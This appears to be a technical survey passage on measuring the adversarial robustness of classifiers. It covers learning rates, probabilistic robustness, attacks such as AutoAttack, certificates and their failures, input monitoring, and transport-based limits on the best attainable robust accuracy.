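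Two papers removed the exponential in 2026. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, did so for the case in which some classifier in the class has a robust risk of 0. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved it for that case and obtained the best possible rate in general. With d now standing for the ordinary VC dimension, the number of examples needed is proportional to

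(d + log(1/δ)) / t if the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, and (d + log(1/δ)) / t² otherwise.

These are the rates for learning with no adversary, up to a constant factor, and they hold for every relation.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's method for the first case keeps each training message with probability 1/2, finds the classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on the kept messages, and takes a majority vote of the classifiers from all possible subsets. A classifier trained on a subset that includes a message labels every allowed version of it correctly, so votes against the correct label come only from subsets that left the message out. A class of VC dimension d cannot produce enough different patterns of error for these votes to form a majority often. If each training message in turn is removed and used as a test, the vote fails on at most 60d of them, however many there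 are.

This method takes a lot of computing time. It can use a random selection of subsets instead of all of them, but Montasser proves that for some classes, a learner that can access the class only by running this minimisation must run it at least 2^(d+1) − 1 times. For d = 10 that is 2,047 training runs, each harder than ordinary training.

This is compatible with an earlier result that appears to conflict with it. Montasser and colleagues recount that a learner can tell some pairs of Gaussian distributions in d dimensions apart after a fixed number of examples, while robust learning needs a number that grows roughly as √d. The general rates must cover the hardest distribution, and for halfspaces in d dimensions they already allow for a number of examples proportional to d + 1. An adversary can therefore make an easy distribution harder to learn without increasing the number of examples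 needed for the hardest one.

These theorems concern how much data a learner needs. Measuring the robust accuracy of a trained classifier requires only data held out of training, and the Hoeffding margin then applies for any hypothesis class.

### Averaging over the allowed set

An input counts towards robust accuracy only if h is right on every member of N(x). *Probabilistic robustness* is instead the probability that h is right on a z drawn at random from N(x), averaged over inputs. If every member is equally likely, the threshold classifier scores 8/9, or 89 per cent, the same as under Tibo and colleagues' measure, while its robust accuracy is 67 per cent. Probabilistic robustness is never lower than robust accuracy, because every input that counts towards robust accuracy contributes a full 1 to the average.

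A common variant counts an input as a success if h errs on at most a fraction κ of that input's allowed set. The threshold classifier scores 4/6 with κ = 0.1 and 6/6 with κ = 0.4, so a tester can raise the score by choosing a larger κ.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, prefer the plain average, which they call *tower robustness*. They consider robust accuracy too strict to be informative and think the expected share of failures is what matters in practice. That is right for a camera with a noisy sensor, but wrong for a spam filter, because a spammer will look for the one version that gets through and send it many times.

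Their method tests each input separately. It draws random altered copies and uses an exact binomial test to decide whether the share of errors is at most κ, with a probability of at most α of passing an input that should fail. If 22 copies are all classified correctly, for example, the input passes at κ = α = 0.1. At κ = α = 0.01 it takes 459. From the share q of inputs that pass, Mu and Lim derive

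(1 − κ)(q − α)/(1 + α) < tower robustness < 1 − κ + κq/(1 − α).

If q is 95 per cent and κ and α are both 0.01, the limits are 92.1 and 99.96 per cent. A direct calculation gives 1 − α where the stated lower limit has 1 + α, so the stated limit is valid but lower than necessary.

They applied this to six training methods, using 10,000 test images for each. For CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8/255, a network trained with CVaR, a method that concentrates on the worst-scoring share of random changes, had the highest lower limit, at just over 90.6 per cent. A network trained on images altered by an attack came second, at slightly above 80 per cent. These figures must come from smaller values of κ and α than Mu and Lim's default of 0.1 for both, because at the default the lower limit cannot exceed 73.6 per cent even if every image passes.

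Tower robustness is the probability that h correctly classifies a random altered copy of a random input. A simpler way to estimate it is to draw one altered copy of each test image and compute the fraction that h classifies correctly. This method doesn't need κ or α, and with 10,000 images its Hoeffding margin is 1.4 points. Mu and Lim's limits need that margin too, because q is estimated from a sample.

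Random sampling cannot replace a search for the worst case. If h errs on one in 10,000 members of N(x), a random sample of 459 members will include an error less than 5 per cent of the time.

Ignoring rare failures can make it possible to learn with fewer examples, at least for a proper learner. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that for any share ρ up to 0.3, there is a class for which bringing the best robust risk on a sample within t of the best true robust risk requires a number of examples proportional to log(1/ρ)/t². If h may fail on a share ρ of each allowed set, a number proportional to 1/t² is enough, as in ordinary learning.

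### Unknown distributions of changes

An average over N(x) depends on the probability of each change, which testers seldom know. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, 2026, first released in November 2025) therefore take the lowest average over a set of permitted distributions. If the set includes every distribution on N(x), the lowest average comes from putting all the probability on the worst input, so the result is robust accuracy again. With a smaller set, the result lies between robust accuracy and the average under any distribution in the set.

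Suppose that a permitted distribution in the row of six must give each allowed message a probability of at least 20 per cent. The worst such distribution for message 3 gives message 4 a probability of 60 per cent, so h is right 40 per cent of the time. It is also right 40 per cent of the time under the worst distribution for message 4. The score is therefore (4 + 0.4 + 0.4)/6, or 80 per cent, which lies between the scores of 67 and 89 per cent.

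For images, Wang and colleagues use a small neural network to search for the worst distribution. The network outputs the parameters of a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, from which the program draws coarse noise patterns. The program enlarges these to the image's size and limits them to the permitted range. Training adjusts the network, but not the classifier, so that the noise lowers the classifier's margin for the correct class. After training, the program draws noise for each test image and counts how often the prediction remains correct.

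They tested four network designs on each of three image collections, with pixel changes of up to 16/255. The table gives results for one design, ResNet18, as percentages.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 87.72 | 63.38 | 56.99 |
| Uniform random noise | 97.21 | 91.48 | 95.17 |
| Learned noise distribution | 76.29 | 58.65 | 53.20 |
| AutoAttack | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

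The robustness figures count only images that the classifier gets right without noise, which is why some exceed ordinary accuracy. Over all CIFAR-10 test images, the figure for the learned distribution is about 67 per cent. Uniform noise (second row) rarely makes these networks misclassify an image, but the attack (last row) found a change that does so for nearly every image.

Wang and colleagues' experiments don't support their claim that the estimate shows how robust the model is *at least*. They acknowledge that a limited mixture can miss the worst permitted distribution, which makes the estimate too high, and their results show that the search misses it by a wide margin. Distributions that may depend on both the image and its label include those that depend on the label alone, so the lowest average for the more flexible kind cannot be higher. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, however, the search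 found 76.27 per cent for the more flexible kind and 64.88 per cent for the restricted kind, so the first figure is at least 11 points too high. Replacing the network that supplies image features to the search raised that figure to 86.41 per cent, although the classifier under test had not changed. The estimate is a better guide to unfamiliar noise than a score for uniform noise alone, but the true minimum may be well below it.

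## Bounding robust accuracy with attacks and certificates

A tester can sometimes measure robust accuracy by checking every member of N(x), such as the 243 versions of a five-word message with two permitted replacements per word. A CIFAR-10 photograph has too many allowed versions to check. It consists of 3,072 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. With a limit of 8/255, an adversary can raise or lower each value by up to 8. Most values can therefore be set to any of 17 numbers, so the allowed set contains up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images.

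Testers therefore use attacks, which search N(x) for an input that the classifier h gets wrong, and certificates, which prove that no member of N(x) changes the prediction.

### An upper bound and a lower bound

If an attack finds an error, h is not robust at x. If it finds none, either h is robust at x or the attack missed an error. The share of test inputs for which an attack finds no error is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy over the test set. Salvatore and colleagues point out that even a strong attack gives only an upper bound, because someone may discover a stronger one.

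Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. An input that h labels correctly and that has a certificate definitely counts as robustly correct, but an input without a certificate may be robust too.

In the row of six messages, suppose an attack tries only the next higher-numbered message. It finds the change from message 3 to message 4 but misses the change from 4 to 3, so it fails on five of the six messages and gives an upper bound of 5/6. If a conservative certificate covers only messages 1 and 6, the lower bound is 2/6. The true robust accuracy, 4/6, lies between these bounds.

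Suppose that, of 1,000 test messages, 620 survive the attack and 550 are both correctly labelled and certified. Robust accuracy on these messages is then between 55 and 62 per cent, with 70 messages undecided. For the whole distribution D, the tester widens this range by the Hoeffding margin of 4.3 points at each end, which gives 50.7 to 66.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With the same shares among 10,000 messages, the range would be 53.6 to 63.4 per cent. More messages reduce the margin, but only a stronger attack or a tighter certificate can close the seven-point gap between the bounds.

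Both bounds must concern the same relation, except that the attack may search only part of N(x) and the certificate may cover more than N(x). An error outside N(x) does not count against h, and a proof about only part of N(x) does not rule out errors in the rest.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most published robust accuracy scores for images come from AutoAttack, which combines four attacks under one fixed limit on how much the image can change. Two of them repeatedly alter the image in the direction that most increases the network's error, moving it back whenever it exceeds the limit. Another looks for the nearest image that the network labels differently. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches and needs only the network's outputs. An image counts as robustly classified if the network still labels it correctly under each of the four attacks.

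RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare networks. The 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues leads its CIFAR-10 list for changes of up to 8/255, with a score of 73.71 per cent. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still placed that network first in June. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust networks on the list in July, none published after 2024. The leading network labels 93.68 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, while the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison labels 99.5 per cent correctly.

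Bunzel names a different network as the most robust, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28 per cent, but a later attack lowered this to 73.10 per cent. RobustBench now ranks networks by their lowest score under any known attack. It lists three cases in which this reversed an apparent improvement from modifying an existing robust network.

| Modification | Original network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, later attack |
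|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, added to another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, which makes it hard to work out which changes to the image would help an attack. The later attack used a smooth substitute for this step to choose its changes. For the network with the neural ODE block, reusing altered images made to fool the original network was enough. The gains AutoAttack had measured for all three modifications came from errors it had missed.

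RobustBench gives a proven robust accuracy for only one network on this list, a small one with five layers. The network classifies 32.64 per cent of images correctly under AutoAttack, and 32.24 per cent are proven robust, so robustness is unknown for only about 40 of the 10,000 test images. But it labels only 44.73 per cent of unaltered images correctly. For the leading network, the list gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

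### Curves over all sizes of change

Robust accuracy at one size doesn't show how quickly a network fails as changes get larger. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore measure it at every size ε. For the threshold classifier in the row of six, the smallest number of edits that causes an error is 3, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for messages 1 to 6. The robust accuracy at any ε is the fraction of these numbers that exceed ε.

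| Edits allowed | Threshold classifier | Always "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6/6 | 3/6 |
| 1 | 4/6 | 3/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/6 |

The threshold classifier ranks first if the adversary can make one edit, but the constant classifier ranks first if the adversary can make two.

Scionis and colleagues estimate such curves for networks by using attacks that search for the smallest change that causes an error. An attack may find a change larger than the true minimum, so these curves are also upper bounds. Their *attack frontier* takes, for each image, the smallest change found by any of seven attacks, with repeated runs from different starting points.

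Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they look for a combination that takes less. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries (forward or backward passes through the network) to whichever attack brings the average curve closest to the frontier for the number of queries added. They chose the combination using 17 networks and tested it on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each network. The table compares it with AutoAttack at 12,000 queries per image. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values.

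| Distance | Networks on which its curve was at least as close to the frontier | Networks on which its score at the usual size was at least as low | Average score relative to AutoAttack's |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower score means a stronger attack. The largest improvement was on an ImageNet network whose L2 score fell from 20.3 to 15.5 per cent, so AutoAttack's score can be considerably too high. But at the L∞ size that the main leaderboards use, AutoAttack was slightly stronger. The comparison of curves is biased towards the new method, because its own pool of attacks defines the frontier. A curve close to the frontier may also be far from the true curve. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such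 attacks cannot faithfully test defences that obscure gradients.

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks by AutoAttack score at ten perturbation sizes. Across these sizes, 17 of 20 networks changed rank by at least five places for L2 perturbations of CIFAR-10 images, and all ten changed by at least two places for L∞ perturbations of ImageNet images. Near ties explain some of these changes. At the usual L∞ size, for example, three of the ImageNet networks scored 53.9, 53.8 and 53.0 per cent. Only one pair of L∞ curves crossed beyond the usual size, so most of the L∞ changes in rank must occur at smaller sizes.

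To rank networks without choosing a size of change, they compare the area under each network's curve with the area under a *defence frontier*, which uses, for each image, the network that withstood the largest change. The choice of distance still matters, since the network that ranked first of 20 for L∞ ranked sixteenth for L2. A tester who knows the adversary's limit should look at the curve at that limit, because an average over all sizes can hide a weakness there.

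Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new network if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, since further queries can only lower the new curve. This saves time but does not prove that the established network is more robust, because a stronger attack might lower the established network's curve further. A proof would need a certificate for the established network that puts its lower bound above the new network's upper bound.

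### From a score margin to a safe radius

The Lipschitz check described earlier tests whether a prediction is safe at a given radius, and the same reasoning can also give a radius at which the prediction is safe. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* does this for networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and every layer except the last then sets negative numbers to zero.

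1. The *operator norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. If a layer's matrix has a norm of 1.5, two inputs a distance r apart are at most 1.5r apart after the multiplication.
2. Setting negative numbers to zero never moves two numbers further apart, so the bound still holds after this step.
3. The product of the norms of all layers before the last limits how much the distance can grow. If there are two such layers, with norms of 1.5 and 2, it can at most triple.
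4. The last layer computes each class's score from its own row of weights. Subtracting one row from another and taking the length of the result limits how fast the difference between those two scores can change. If this length is 0.8, the Lipschitz bound L for the difference is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.
5. As in the earlier check, the other class cannot overtake the predicted class while L × r is less than the predicted class's lead, m. The safe radius is therefore m/L, so a lead of 6 gives 6/2.4 = 2.5.

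With more than two classes, the safe radius is the smallest of these ratios, which is not always the runner-up's. For example, a lead of 3 over the runner-up with L = 2 gives a ratio of 1.5, but a lead of 4 over the third class with L = 4 gives a ratio of 1, so the safe radius is 1.

For the row of six, let message number x have a spam score of x − 3.5 and a legitimate score of 3.5 − x. The leads for messages 1 to 6 are then 5, 3, 1, 1, 3 and 5. One edit changes the difference between the scores by 2, so the correct bound is L = 2. The table also shows the results when the program uses a bound that is too large or too small.

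| Bound L | Messages certified for one edit | Certified share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 4/6 |
| 4 (too large) | 1, 6 | 2/6 |
| 0.8 (too small) | all six | 6/6 |

A bound that is too large leaves some robust messages without a certificate but never certifies a message wrongly, while one that is too small produces false proofs, here for messages 3 and 4.

### False certificates

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* shows that this can happen in practice. Its team trained a network on MNIST digits with no defence. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which leaves the predictions essentially unchanged. Because of a bug, the program that Leino and colleagues had released computed far too small a bound for this network. It reported that 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test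 images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. The team found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so true robust accuracy on the test set was at most 13.18 per cent.

A correct lower bound cannot exceed an upper bound for the same images and relation, so running an attack is a quick way to check a certificate. This check can expose a false certificate but cannot show that a certificate is sound.

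The team found two other faults. The program certified, at any radius, any output that gave all the classes equal scores, and an adversary who knew the network's weights could search for an input that produced such an output. Rounding could also turn a very small bound into zero.

Even without bugs, the usual way to estimate an operator norm can produce a bound that is too small. The *power method* takes a vector, repeatedly turns it towards the direction that the matrix stretches most, and measures how much the matrix stretches it. No vector is stretched by more than the operator norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. The verified certifier uses *Gram iteration*, which approaches it from above. It repeatedly multiplies the transpose of the matrix by the matrix itself, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then undoes the repeated squaring by taking further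 roots. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other alone, the norm is 2 and the estimates are:

| Iterations | Power method, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

The team wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks programs against mathematical specifications. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, which removes rounding error from the bounds, although some other floating-point problems remain. It also assumes a few standard facts about matrices, and it handles only the simple networks described above, without constant terms.

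The verified program certified almost as many predictions as the unverified one. On MNIST, at an L2 radius of 0.3, it certified 95.74 per cent, compared with 95.76 per cent for the unverified program. Attacks put the upper bound 1.72 points higher. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.141, 35.95 per cent of test images were correctly classified and certified, 0.22 points below the unverified figure. The main drawback is the restriction to simple networks, since the best unverified result at that radius was 78.1 per cent. Computing the bounds took 20 minutes for a dataset of clothing images and hours for CIFAR-10, but certifying each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds.

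### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that even a correct certificate does not imply security. A certificate can cover a wrong prediction, and a deployed system does not know the true label. The message it receives may also already be an adversarial example. Such a message can still have a certificate, so a certificate does not show that the message is untampered.

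A certificate for one distance may give little protection under another. If an input consists of d numbers, an L2 certificate of radius r covers changing all of them by the same amount only up to r/√d. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, a radius of 0.3 covers a change of about 0.011 to every pixel. The common L∞ limit of 0.3 allows every pixel to change by 28 times as much.

Publishing certificates could help an attacker by showing where a search would be pointless, so Cullen and colleagues want only trusted users to see them.

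A certificate covers only the changes allowed by the relation it names. Suppose the filter receives message 2, for which it has a one-edit certificate. If the sender made at most one edit, the original was message 1, 2 or 3. The filter labels all three legitimate, so any tampering did not change the answer. If the sender could make two edits, the original might have been message 4, which is spam. The certificate is still correct, but it does not protect against two edits. This reasoning depends on R being symmetric. Under a one-way relation, the proof would have to cover the messages that could have been changed into message 2.

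Cullen and colleagues claim that only the absence of a certificate gives reliable, actionable information. This seems too strong, since they accept that predictions stay constant when the attacker respects the certified limit. They agree with the objection that partial protection is better than none, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other safeguards and to produce "security theater". They offer no measurements to support this claim about people's behaviour. They are right, though, that a certified score is useful for security only if the system's owner has reason to believe that attackers stay within the relation.

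### Monitoring related pairs that occur

Gupta and colleagues monitor the inputs that a deployed model receives, whereas attacks and certificates concern inputs that an adversary might present. Their tool, Clemont, stores each input with the model's decision. When a new input arrives, Clemont searches for similar earlier inputs and raises an alarm if any received a different decision. It lists those inputs so that a person can examine them. Clemont needs neither true labels nor access to the model's internals.

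A single alarm proves that a classifier is not globally robust, because a globally robust classifier never triggers one. If there are no alarms, the classifier may still fail on pairs that have not occurred. For example, the threshold classifier triggers no alarm when messages 1, 3, 5 and 6 from the row of six arrive. If message 4 arrives next, the monitor reports messages 3 and 4, even though the classifier is right about both. An alarm is therefore a reason to check both decisions, but it does not prove that either is wrong.

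This suits *individual fairness*, the requirement that a decision system treat similar people alike. If a bank approves one applicant and refuses another with nearly the same record, the difference needs an explanation even if nobody can say which decision was correct. Gupta and colleagues tested models on three standard fairness data sets and found violations in most cases, though fewer with models trained to be fair. The result depends on which features count towards similarity, and a poor choice of features could hide unfair treatment or flag reasonable distinctions.

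They also monitored image classifiers on sequences that included deliberately altered images. On CIFAR-10, the leading network of Bartoldson and colleagues had about a fifth of the violation rate of an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, a robust network's rate was only 8 per cent lower than a weaker one's.

The time and memory Clemont needs depend on the number of earlier inputs and the size of each input. Comparing a new input with every earlier one was fastest when there were fewer of them. For larger numbers, Clemont can build a search index, update it periodically, and compare the new input directly with those that arrived since the last update. On the Adult data set, which has 48,800 records, one indexed method took 1.21 milliseconds per decision and 360 megabytes of memory. ImageNet photographs, with about 150,500 numbers each, took 0.62 seconds per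 decision and 65 gigabytes, even with 16 parallel threads.

A monitor can miss a successful attack. If a spammer turns message 4 into message 3 and sends only message 3, the monitor has no record of the original to compare it with. Spammers who try several versions until one gets through are easier to catch, because the filter will have given similar messages different labels. Gupta and colleagues plan to build a monitor for spam filters that warns users when this happens.

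## The highest robust accuracy any classifier can reach

Attacks and certificates bound the robust accuracy of one particular classifier, but the relation R and the data distribution D together set an upper limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier.

### Conflicts between inputs

Suppose x and x′ have different true labels, and some input z belongs to both N(x) and N(x′). An adversary can present z in place of either. A classifier h gives z only one label, so it fails on at least one of x and x′. The pair x, x′ is called a *conflict*. The two inputs need not be related to each other. For example, in the row of six messages with one edit allowed, message 2 cannot become message 4, but both can become message 3.

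The *conflict graph* joins every two inputs that conflict. For the six messages it has three edges:

| Conflict | Messages in both allowed sets |
|---|---|
| 2–4 | 3 |
| 3–4 | 3 and 4 |
| 3–5 | 4 |

A *matching* is a set of edges that share no endpoints, such as 2–4 and 3–5. Any classifier fails on at least one message in each of these pairs, so it fails on at least two messages and its robust accuracy is at most 4/6. The threshold classifier reaches this limit. No larger matching exists, because every edge includes message 3 or 4.

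With two classes and equally likely inputs, the largest matching always gives the exact limit. By a theorem of graph theory, one can then break every conflict by giving up as many inputs as the matching has edges. The remaining inputs do not conflict, so a classifier can label the whole allowed set of each one with that input's true label. Giving up messages 3 and 4 produces the threshold classifier, while giving up messages 4 and 5 produces the filter with its threshold between 4 and 5. This is why that filter also scored 4/6 earlier.

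If R preserves labels, there are no conflicts, because z would need to have the true labels of both x and x′. A classifier that gives every input its true label then has a robust accuracy of 100 per cent. A limit below 100 per cent therefore means R relates some inputs that have different true labels. The limit assumes the classifier always answers. The earlier filter that abstains on message 4 scored 5/6 under the rule that accepts abstentions on altered messages.

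### The limit as a transport cost

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extend this reasoning to any distribution with two equally likely classes. A *transport plan* pairs all the probability in one class with all the probability in the other. Pairing x with x′ costs 0 if their allowed sets overlap and 1 if they do not. The *transport cost* T is the lowest average cost of any plan, and the theorem is:

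T = 1 − 2 × (least robust risk of any classifier).

In the row of six, each message has probability 1/3 within its class. One plan pairs 2 with 4, 3 with 5, and 1 with 6. The first two pairs have cost 0 and the last has cost 1, so the average cost is 1/3. No plan has a lower average, because message 1 conflicts with nothing, so any pair containing it has cost 1. The lowest possible robust risk is also 1/3, and one minus twice this risk equals the average cost: 1 − 2 × 1/3 = 1/3.

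The lower bound on robust risk has a short proof. The minimum-cost plan pairs a share 1 − T of each class at zero cost. On every such pair, h is robustly correct on at most one of the two inputs, so its robust risk is at least (1 − T)/2. The harder half of the proof shows that some classifier achieves this bound, and for a finite set of inputs it is essentially the matching theorem.

Apart from technical conditions on continuity, R can be any relation that leaves the adversary at least one option. A tester only has to decide whether two allowed sets overlap. Under a pixel distance limit of ε, they overlap when the two images are at most 2ε apart. Under word substitution, they overlap when the sentences have the same length and share at least one permitted word at each position. This is quick to check even when the sentences have many permitted versions.

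### When the best robust classifier is less accurate

The classifier with the highest robust accuracy may not be the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the case in which each class follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same spread. Suppose a spam filter measures 101 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. One strong feature averages 2 in spam and −2 in legitimate mail. The other 100 are weak and average 0.2 in spam and −0.2 in legitimate mail. An adversary who can change every feature by 0.2 can erase the difference between the classes in all the weak features, but can only lower the strong feature's average in spam from 2 to 1.8.

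| Features used | Ordinary risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| All 101, weighted for the highest ordinary accuracy | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| The strong feature only | 2.3% | 3.6% |

The second filter has the lowest robust risk of any classifier, but about ten times the ordinary risk of the first. More data or better training cannot remove this trade-off, because each filter is the best possible for its purpose.

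### Early comparisons with trained networks

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues compared the limit with the robust accuracy of networks trained on attacked images. They used two classes each from MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 photographs. For each class they took 2,000 training images, found which pairs were within 2ε of each other in L2 distance, and computed the best matching.

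The networks fell short of the limit, and the gap grew with ε. Training stopped converging once ε passed 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 had the lowest threshold even though its two classes were the furthest apart, in that an adversary needed a much larger ε than on the other datasets to reduce the best attainable accuracy to chance. Conflicts between the sampled CIFAR-10 images therefore cannot explain why training failed at such a small ε.

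For L∞ changes, the limit was almost always 100 per cent until ε reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that size an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the limit falls to 50 per cent.

### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, a randomized classifier can sometimes do better than any deterministic one, and conflicts between pairs of inputs no longer determine the highest robust accuracy. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, therefore use a conflict *hypergraph*, whose *hyperedges* can join more than two inputs. Inputs from different classes form a hyperedge when their allowed sets all share at least one input.

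Suppose the filter has a third label, "newsletter", and there are three equally likely messages, one from each class. If every pair conflicts, a filter that does not randomise can be robustly correct on only one message, for an accuracy of 1/3. Randomising helps if no message belongs to all three allowed sets. When the filter receives a message that belongs to two of the sets, it can choose between the two corresponding labels with equal probability. It then classifies each original message correctly half the time, as long as the adversary cannot predict the choice. If one message belongs to all three allowed sets, the filter has to divide its probability there among three labels, and the limit is 1/3 again.

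When the relation allows any input within a distance ε, three allowed sets can overlap in pairs with or without all sharing a point. If three images lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, their allowed sets overlap in pairs once ε reaches 0.5, but all three share a point only once ε reaches about 0.577.

Dai and colleagues compute the limit with a linear program. Write p(x) for the probability of x, and q(x) for the probability that the classifier is right about x when the adversary makes the worst choice for it. The program maximises

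Σ p(x) q(x), where no q(x) is negative and the q values on each hyperedge add up to at most 1.

A hyperedge may also consist of one input, which keeps each q(x) at or below 1. For classifiers that do not randomise, only the pairs matter, but finding the exact limit with three or more classes is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. With two classes, randomising does not raise the limit.

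Hyperedges of more than two images had little effect on the limit in practice. With three classes and 1,000 images per class, they changed it only after the lowest possible risk exceeded 0.4. On the full CIFAR-10 training set at an L2 distance of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million hyperedges of three images and 10 million of four, and neither kind changed the computed limit. They could not compute hyperedges of more than four images, but a separate calculation showed that, at small distances, some classifier came close to the limit computed from pairs alone.

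Trained networks fell far short of the highest possible robust accuracy. On planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, a trained network had a robust risk of about 0.6 at a distance where the lowest possible risk was nearly 0. Guessing at random among three equally common classes gives a risk of 0.67.

### Limits for other loss functions

Robust risk counts wrong answers, but developers usually train networks to minimise *cross-entropy*, which is −ln q when the network gives the correct label probability q. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the limits to cross-entropy and several other losses. With fixed allowed sets, the constraints in the linear program stay the same, and the program minimises the average of −ln q(x) instead.

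In the row of six, the classifier with the lowest worst-case average cross-entropy is certain about messages 1, 2, 5 and 6 and gives each label a probability of 1/2 on messages 3 and 4. In the worst case, it gives the correct label a probability of 1 for originals 1 and 6 and 1/2 for the other four, so its average cross-entropy is (4 × ln 2)/6, or about 0.46. The threshold classifier's cross-entropy is infinite, because it gives the correct label a probability of 0 when the adversary turns message 3 into message 4.

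The least robust risk, 0.33, is also a valid lower limit for cross-entropy, since −ln q is never below 1 − q, but it is less informative. A developer who compared it with a training loss that had levelled off at 0.46 might think the loss could still fall. García Trillos and García Trillos tested their method on four MNIST digits with 50 images each. Including conflicts among three classes as well as two made little difference when the changes were small.

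### Uniform bits and photographs

Diochnos and colleagues derive another kind of limit from the errors a classifier already makes. They study error-region risk, the probability that an adversary can reach an input that h gets wrong. If the inputs are strings of n random bits and h errs on 1 per cent of them, changing about 1.17√n bits is enough to raise this risk to 50 per cent when n is large. For n = 10,000 that is 117 bits. Changing twice as many raises the risk to 99 per cent. For every n, including small n, changing 1.52√n bits is enough to reach 50 per cent.

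The proof uses the fact that, among error sets of a given size, the hardest to reach is a ball, such as all the strings with few 1s. In a random string of 10,000 bits, the number of 1s averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, and about 1 per cent of strings have 4,883 or fewer. If h errs on exactly those, an adversary can reach an error from any string with up to 5,000 1s by changing at most 117 of them to 0. This covers half of all strings, and with 117 changes the adversary can reach any other error set of the same size from at least as many.

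Robustness improves only slowly as ordinary accuracy increases. Even if h errs on only one string in a million, about 238 changes are enough. This limit does not apply to a classifier that is right about every string, because it has no error set.

The result does not carry over directly to images because photographs are not uniform random bits. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so most photographs may lie far from a given error set. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover distributions that generate images or voices. Researchers have to measure whether photographs lie close to error sets as random bit strings do, and *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found that this effect is not the only reason existing image classifiers make errors.

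Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, estimated that an imperfect classifier could be more than 93 per cent robust on CIFAR-10 to changes of up to 8/255. They searched for a region, on one side of a flat boundary, that contained a given share of the images but that an adversary could reach from few others. The earlier estimate of robustness was about 82 per cent, and the leading network on RobustBench scores 73.71 per cent.

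Their result shows that a suitable error set exists, but they did not build a classifier with those errors, and they accept that learning one may be much harder. Zhang and Evans also object that such estimates ignore the labels, so the region that is hardest to reach may consist of images that any sensible classifier gets right.

### Separating the causes of a low score

A low robust accuracy can come from the relation, from the limits of the model class, or from training. Suppose a developer can only use filters that block exactly one of the six messages in the row. The filters that block message 4, 5 or 6 all have ordinary accuracy 4/6, so training that ignores the adversary may return any of them. Suppose it returns the filter that blocks message 4.

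| Classifier | Robust risk | Cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all classifiers | 2/6 | the relation |
| Best filter that blocks one message (5 or 6) | 3/6 | the model class |
| Filter that training returned (blocks 4) | 4/6 | training |

Better training can remove only the last 1/6, and a richer model class can remove another 1/6. Reducing the first 2/6 would require a different relation.

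Bartoldson and colleagues found signs that the relation limits scores on CIFAR-10. Their projections of robust accuracy with increasing computing power levelled off below 100 per cent, and people also misclassified many of the altered images that the team's best network got wrong. But the projections apply to one family of networks and training methods, so they cannot by themselves distinguish the effect of the relation from the effects of the other two causes.

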